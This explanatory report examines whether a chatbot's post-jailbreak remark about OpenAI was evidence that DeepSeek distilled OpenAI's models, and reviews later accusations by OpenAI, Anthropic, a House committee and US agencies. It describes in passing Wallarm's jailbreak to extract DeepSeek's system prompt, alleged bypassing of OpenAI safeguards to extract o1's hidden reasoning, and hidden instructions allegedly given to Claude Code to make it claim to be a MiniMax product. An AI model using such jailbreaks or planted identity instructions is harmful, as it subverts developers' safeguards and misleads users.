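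The 26% is also an imperfect base rate. Some of the models that Li and colleagues counted may have learned from OpenAI's outputs. Removing them could lower the rate for undistilled models, which would make the chatbot's remark stronger evidence of distillation. Their figure comes from a particular set of models and questions, and it includes errors unrelated to OpenAI. The 90% is a guess. Phi-4's answers suggest that a developer can distil from GPT and still teach its model the right name, so the true figure may be lower, which would weaken the inference.

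Wallarm's screenshot and the December reports that V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT are not two independent pieces of evidence. After those reports, another mention of OpenAI was unsurprising however DeepSeek had trained the chatbot. Records of accounts and traffic on OpenAI's service would be a different kind of evidence, because they do not depend on the chatbot's description of itself.

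## What did the claim add to the accusation that DeepSeek copied OpenAI?

Wallarm's claim added very little evidence. OpenAI had publicly accused DeepSeek before Wallarm's findings appeared, and the companies that later pressed the accusation relied mainly on records of who had used their models. Neither the congressional committee that investigated DeepSeek in 2025 nor Anthropic, which accused it in 2026, cited Wallarm. Wallarm's screenshot was public, unlike the companies' records, but users had been posting similar answers from V3 since December.

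### The accusations of January 2025

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation. Bloomberg, which broke that story, also reported the week's most specific allegation, that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024.

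On 28 January David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he did not describe the evidence. The next day OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but released no account records or examples.

Nelson's article followed on 31 January and Wallarm's post on 1 February. Wallarm acknowledged in its opening lines that the accusation came first, mentioning "claims" that DeepSeek "may have leveraged models like OpenAI's". It did not say when its researchers questioned the chatbot. If it was after 28 January, they could have got the idea of asking about OpenAI from the news.

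OpenAI accused DeepSeek of breaking a contract. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 forbid customers to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI" and to extract data by automated means. These terms apply to people who use OpenAI's services, so a company that only collected ChatGPT's answers from public web pages, which is how DeepSeek explains their presence in its data, would be in a different position from one that bought accounts to harvest them. Wallarm's screenshot could not show which of these had happened.

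OpenAI got limited sympathy. Nelson pointed out that the company had trained its own models on unlicensed, copyrighted material from the web, and Gizmodo wrote that "there is no violin small enough for OpenAI". The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't affect whether DeepSeek did what OpenAI alleged.

### How the press reported the remark

Wallarm's wording was inconsistent. It called the chatbot's answer "potential evidence of cross-model influence", a cautious but vague phrase, since influence could include anything a model had picked up from the web. But it also described the jailbreak as a way to extract "details about the models used for training and distillation", as if the chatbot had reliable knowledge of them.

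Dark Reading's headline, "DeepSeek Jailbreak Reveals Its Entire System Prompt", presents the extraction as fact and doesn't mention OpenAI. The summary line beneath it adds that "we may even have a clue" to the scandal with OpenAI. In the article, Nelson wrote that Wallarm's researchers "may have induced DeepSeek to admit to rumors" about its training. "May" hedges the claim, but "admit" implies that the rumours were true. Further down, Nelson reported that Wallarm had stopped short of calling the remark proof of intellectual property theft, and he quoted Novikov's caution about it. He was much less careful about the system prompt, writing that the researchers had extracted it "word for word".

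SecurityWeek did nearly the reverse. It reported that Wallarm's researchers "claimed in a February 1 blog post" to have obtained the prompt, although it wrote in its summary line that their method had "exposed" it. It went further than Wallarm on OpenAI, reporting that the chatbot's "post-jailbreak responses suggested that it used OpenAI data in its training process", though Wallarm had published only one such response. SecurityWeek did not include Novikov's caution, which he had given to Dark Reading and which does not appear in Wallarm's post.

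### The House committee's report

On 16 April 2025, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) published its report on DeepSeek. The committee found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used "unlawful model distillation techniques" to copy leading American models. To support the word "unlawful", the report quotes OpenAI's terms of use but no statute.

The committee based this finding on meetings with American industry leaders, who told it they had "high confidence" that the copying had taken place. It wrote that DeepSeek's staff had hidden their identities by buying dozens of accounts under aliases and paying for them through a network of international banking channels. The committee stated this as fact, while CyberScoop's report on the document attributed it to the industry leaders.

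The most detailed evidence is a paragraph in OpenAI's letter to the committee. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its models' safeguards to extract the models' reasoning. OpenAI normally hid the full reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, from users, so a rival who wanted to train on that reasoning would have had to get the model to reveal it.

OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek employees had used OpenAI's models to grade other models' answers and to filter and rewrite training data. Grading can improve a model without teaching it to mention OpenAI, because the model is trained on the scores, which don't include the grader's name.

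Only one of OpenAI's allegations concerned how DeepSeek's model behaved. OpenAI wrote that R1's "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" matched those of OpenAI's models. This could be better evidence than a chatbot's remark about its maker, because the public web contained plenty of text naming OpenAI but much less of o1's hidden reasoning. However, OpenAI's quoted paragraph gives no examples, and two strong reasoning models can resemble each other even if neither copied the other.

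The public has seen only the paragraph of the letter that the House Select Committee on the CCP quoted, because the rest remains in the committee's files. None of the report's 43 notes cites Wallarm, though the committee did cite other security researchers: Cisco on security risks, NowSecure on the phone app and Promptfoo on censorship.

OpenAI supplied much of the evidence for the committee's finding, so the finding should not count as independent confirmation of OpenAI's accusation. Yusuf Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, nevertheless used it that way in testimony to the same committee a year later. He wrote that "independent reporting" had corroborated the finding. He also described it as a finding that DeepSeek had created R1 "from OpenAI models", although the committee's formal conclusion referred only to "leading U.S. AI models".

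### Evidence from accounts and traffic

OpenAI returned to the committee on 12 February 2026 with a memo, which it also released publicly, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). The company accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters in *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* (2026). OpenAI had also detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences, according to Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times (2026). The memo, as quoted by Just Security, said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and used third-party routers to disguise where their requests came from.

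OpenAI said these findings came from activity on its own platform. None of the passages quoted in these accounts mentions Wallarm or relies on what a chatbot wrote about itself. Much of the memo concerns DeepSeek's efforts to train a successor to R1, so it is less informative about the models Wallarm could have tested in January 2025.

Eleven days later Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a more detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had together generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and over 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek.

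Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure details. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek sent traffic in synchronised patterns and shared payment methods, and Anthropic said it had traced them to specific researchers. Requests from these accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade answers against a set of criteria, and rewrite politically sensitive questions so they would be safe under censorship.

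Anthropic's evidence concerned Claude, not OpenAI's models, and Anthropic did not cite Wallarm. It did not say when DeepSeek's activity took place, so its report cannot show that DeepSeek used Claude's answers in the original V3 or R1. Anthropic published totals, descriptions and one approximate example of a prompt, and shared technical indicators privately with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities.

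Records like these can show who asked for what, when, how often and what came back, and an investigator can check them against payment records or another company's logs. If DeepSeek's staff sent thousands of requests for worked reasoning from false accounts, web contamination would not explain those requests. The chatbot's answer to Wallarm contained no information about any account or request.

Account records can prove that DeepSeek's employees collected a model's answers, but not that DeepSeek then used those answers to train a particular model. Proving that it did would take DeepSeek's training data, testimony from its staff, or a distinctive pattern in the finished model that has no other likely source.

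Outsiders also have to trust the companies' summaries, much as they have to trust Wallarm about its jailbreak. Both companies have interests at stake. DeepSeek gives away models that compete with OpenAI's paid products, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported. But the two companies described broadly similar conduct on separate platforms, which makes the accusation more credible than if only one had made it.

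### The US government's accusations in 2026

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China-based actors of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he wrote that the campaigns let foreign firms release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

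The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory on distillation in September. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies considered distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They said DeepSeek's campaign had begun by late 2024, which would be early enough to affect R1.

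However, the agencies' details don't fit the first version of R1 well. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but most of the twelve did not exist when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Claude 3.7 came out that February, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek kept the names R1 and V3 for updated versions, which may explain some of the newer entries. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have influenced the January models, but the list omits o1, the most obvious source for anyone trying to copy OpenAI's reasoning.

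NSA, CISA and FBI do not cite Wallarm in their section on DeepSeek. The only document they cite there is DeepSeek's technical report on V3, for a published training cost that they call misleading because it omits the cost of acquiring data by distillation. They list the models and skills that DeepSeek allegedly copied, but not the records or intelligence behind the list. The agencies may have seen far more evidence than they published, so a reader can give their general accusation some weight without relying on every item in the list.

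The agencies allege that MiniMax gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, hidden instructions meant to convince it that it was a MiniMax product. If a developer collected training data this way, the answers could contain the developer's name instead of Anthropic's, which could affect what a chatbot trained on them says about itself.

### China's reply and the dispute over distillation's importance

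Chinese officials have defended the practice. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published on 17 November, a US official described talks in Chengdu, China, in July. The American side warned that some of the collection could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side replied that distillation was a standard technique in AI development. It said it was open to acting in cases of theft, but made no concrete commitments.

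Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal and is common outside China, and even Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method". Anthropic's complaint, like OpenAI's, is based on its terms, which restrict training competing models on its outputs without permission. Some press reports have confused breaking a company's terms with breaking the law. Fortune (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic had accused the three Chinese laboratories of violating "corporate law", but the post it quoted alleged breaches of Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions.

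Some Chinese researchers have openly described training on OpenAI's outputs. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, translating them with a smaller OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for small Qwen models. A developer's written account of its method is far better evidence than a chatbot's remark, but both papers concern Qwen, not DeepSeek's models.

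The US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

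Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, warned the US Senate in April against treating distillation as the whole problem. She said Chinese companies could also obtain American AI secrets through hacking or insiders, and that some measures against distillation could make American companies less competitive or draw resources away from other threats. She favoured measures that would also help against those threats, such as sharing intelligence and monitoring for misuse.

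Account records can show how many answers DeepSeek's employees collected, but not how much the company gained from them. Measuring that gain would require training comparable models with and without those answers.
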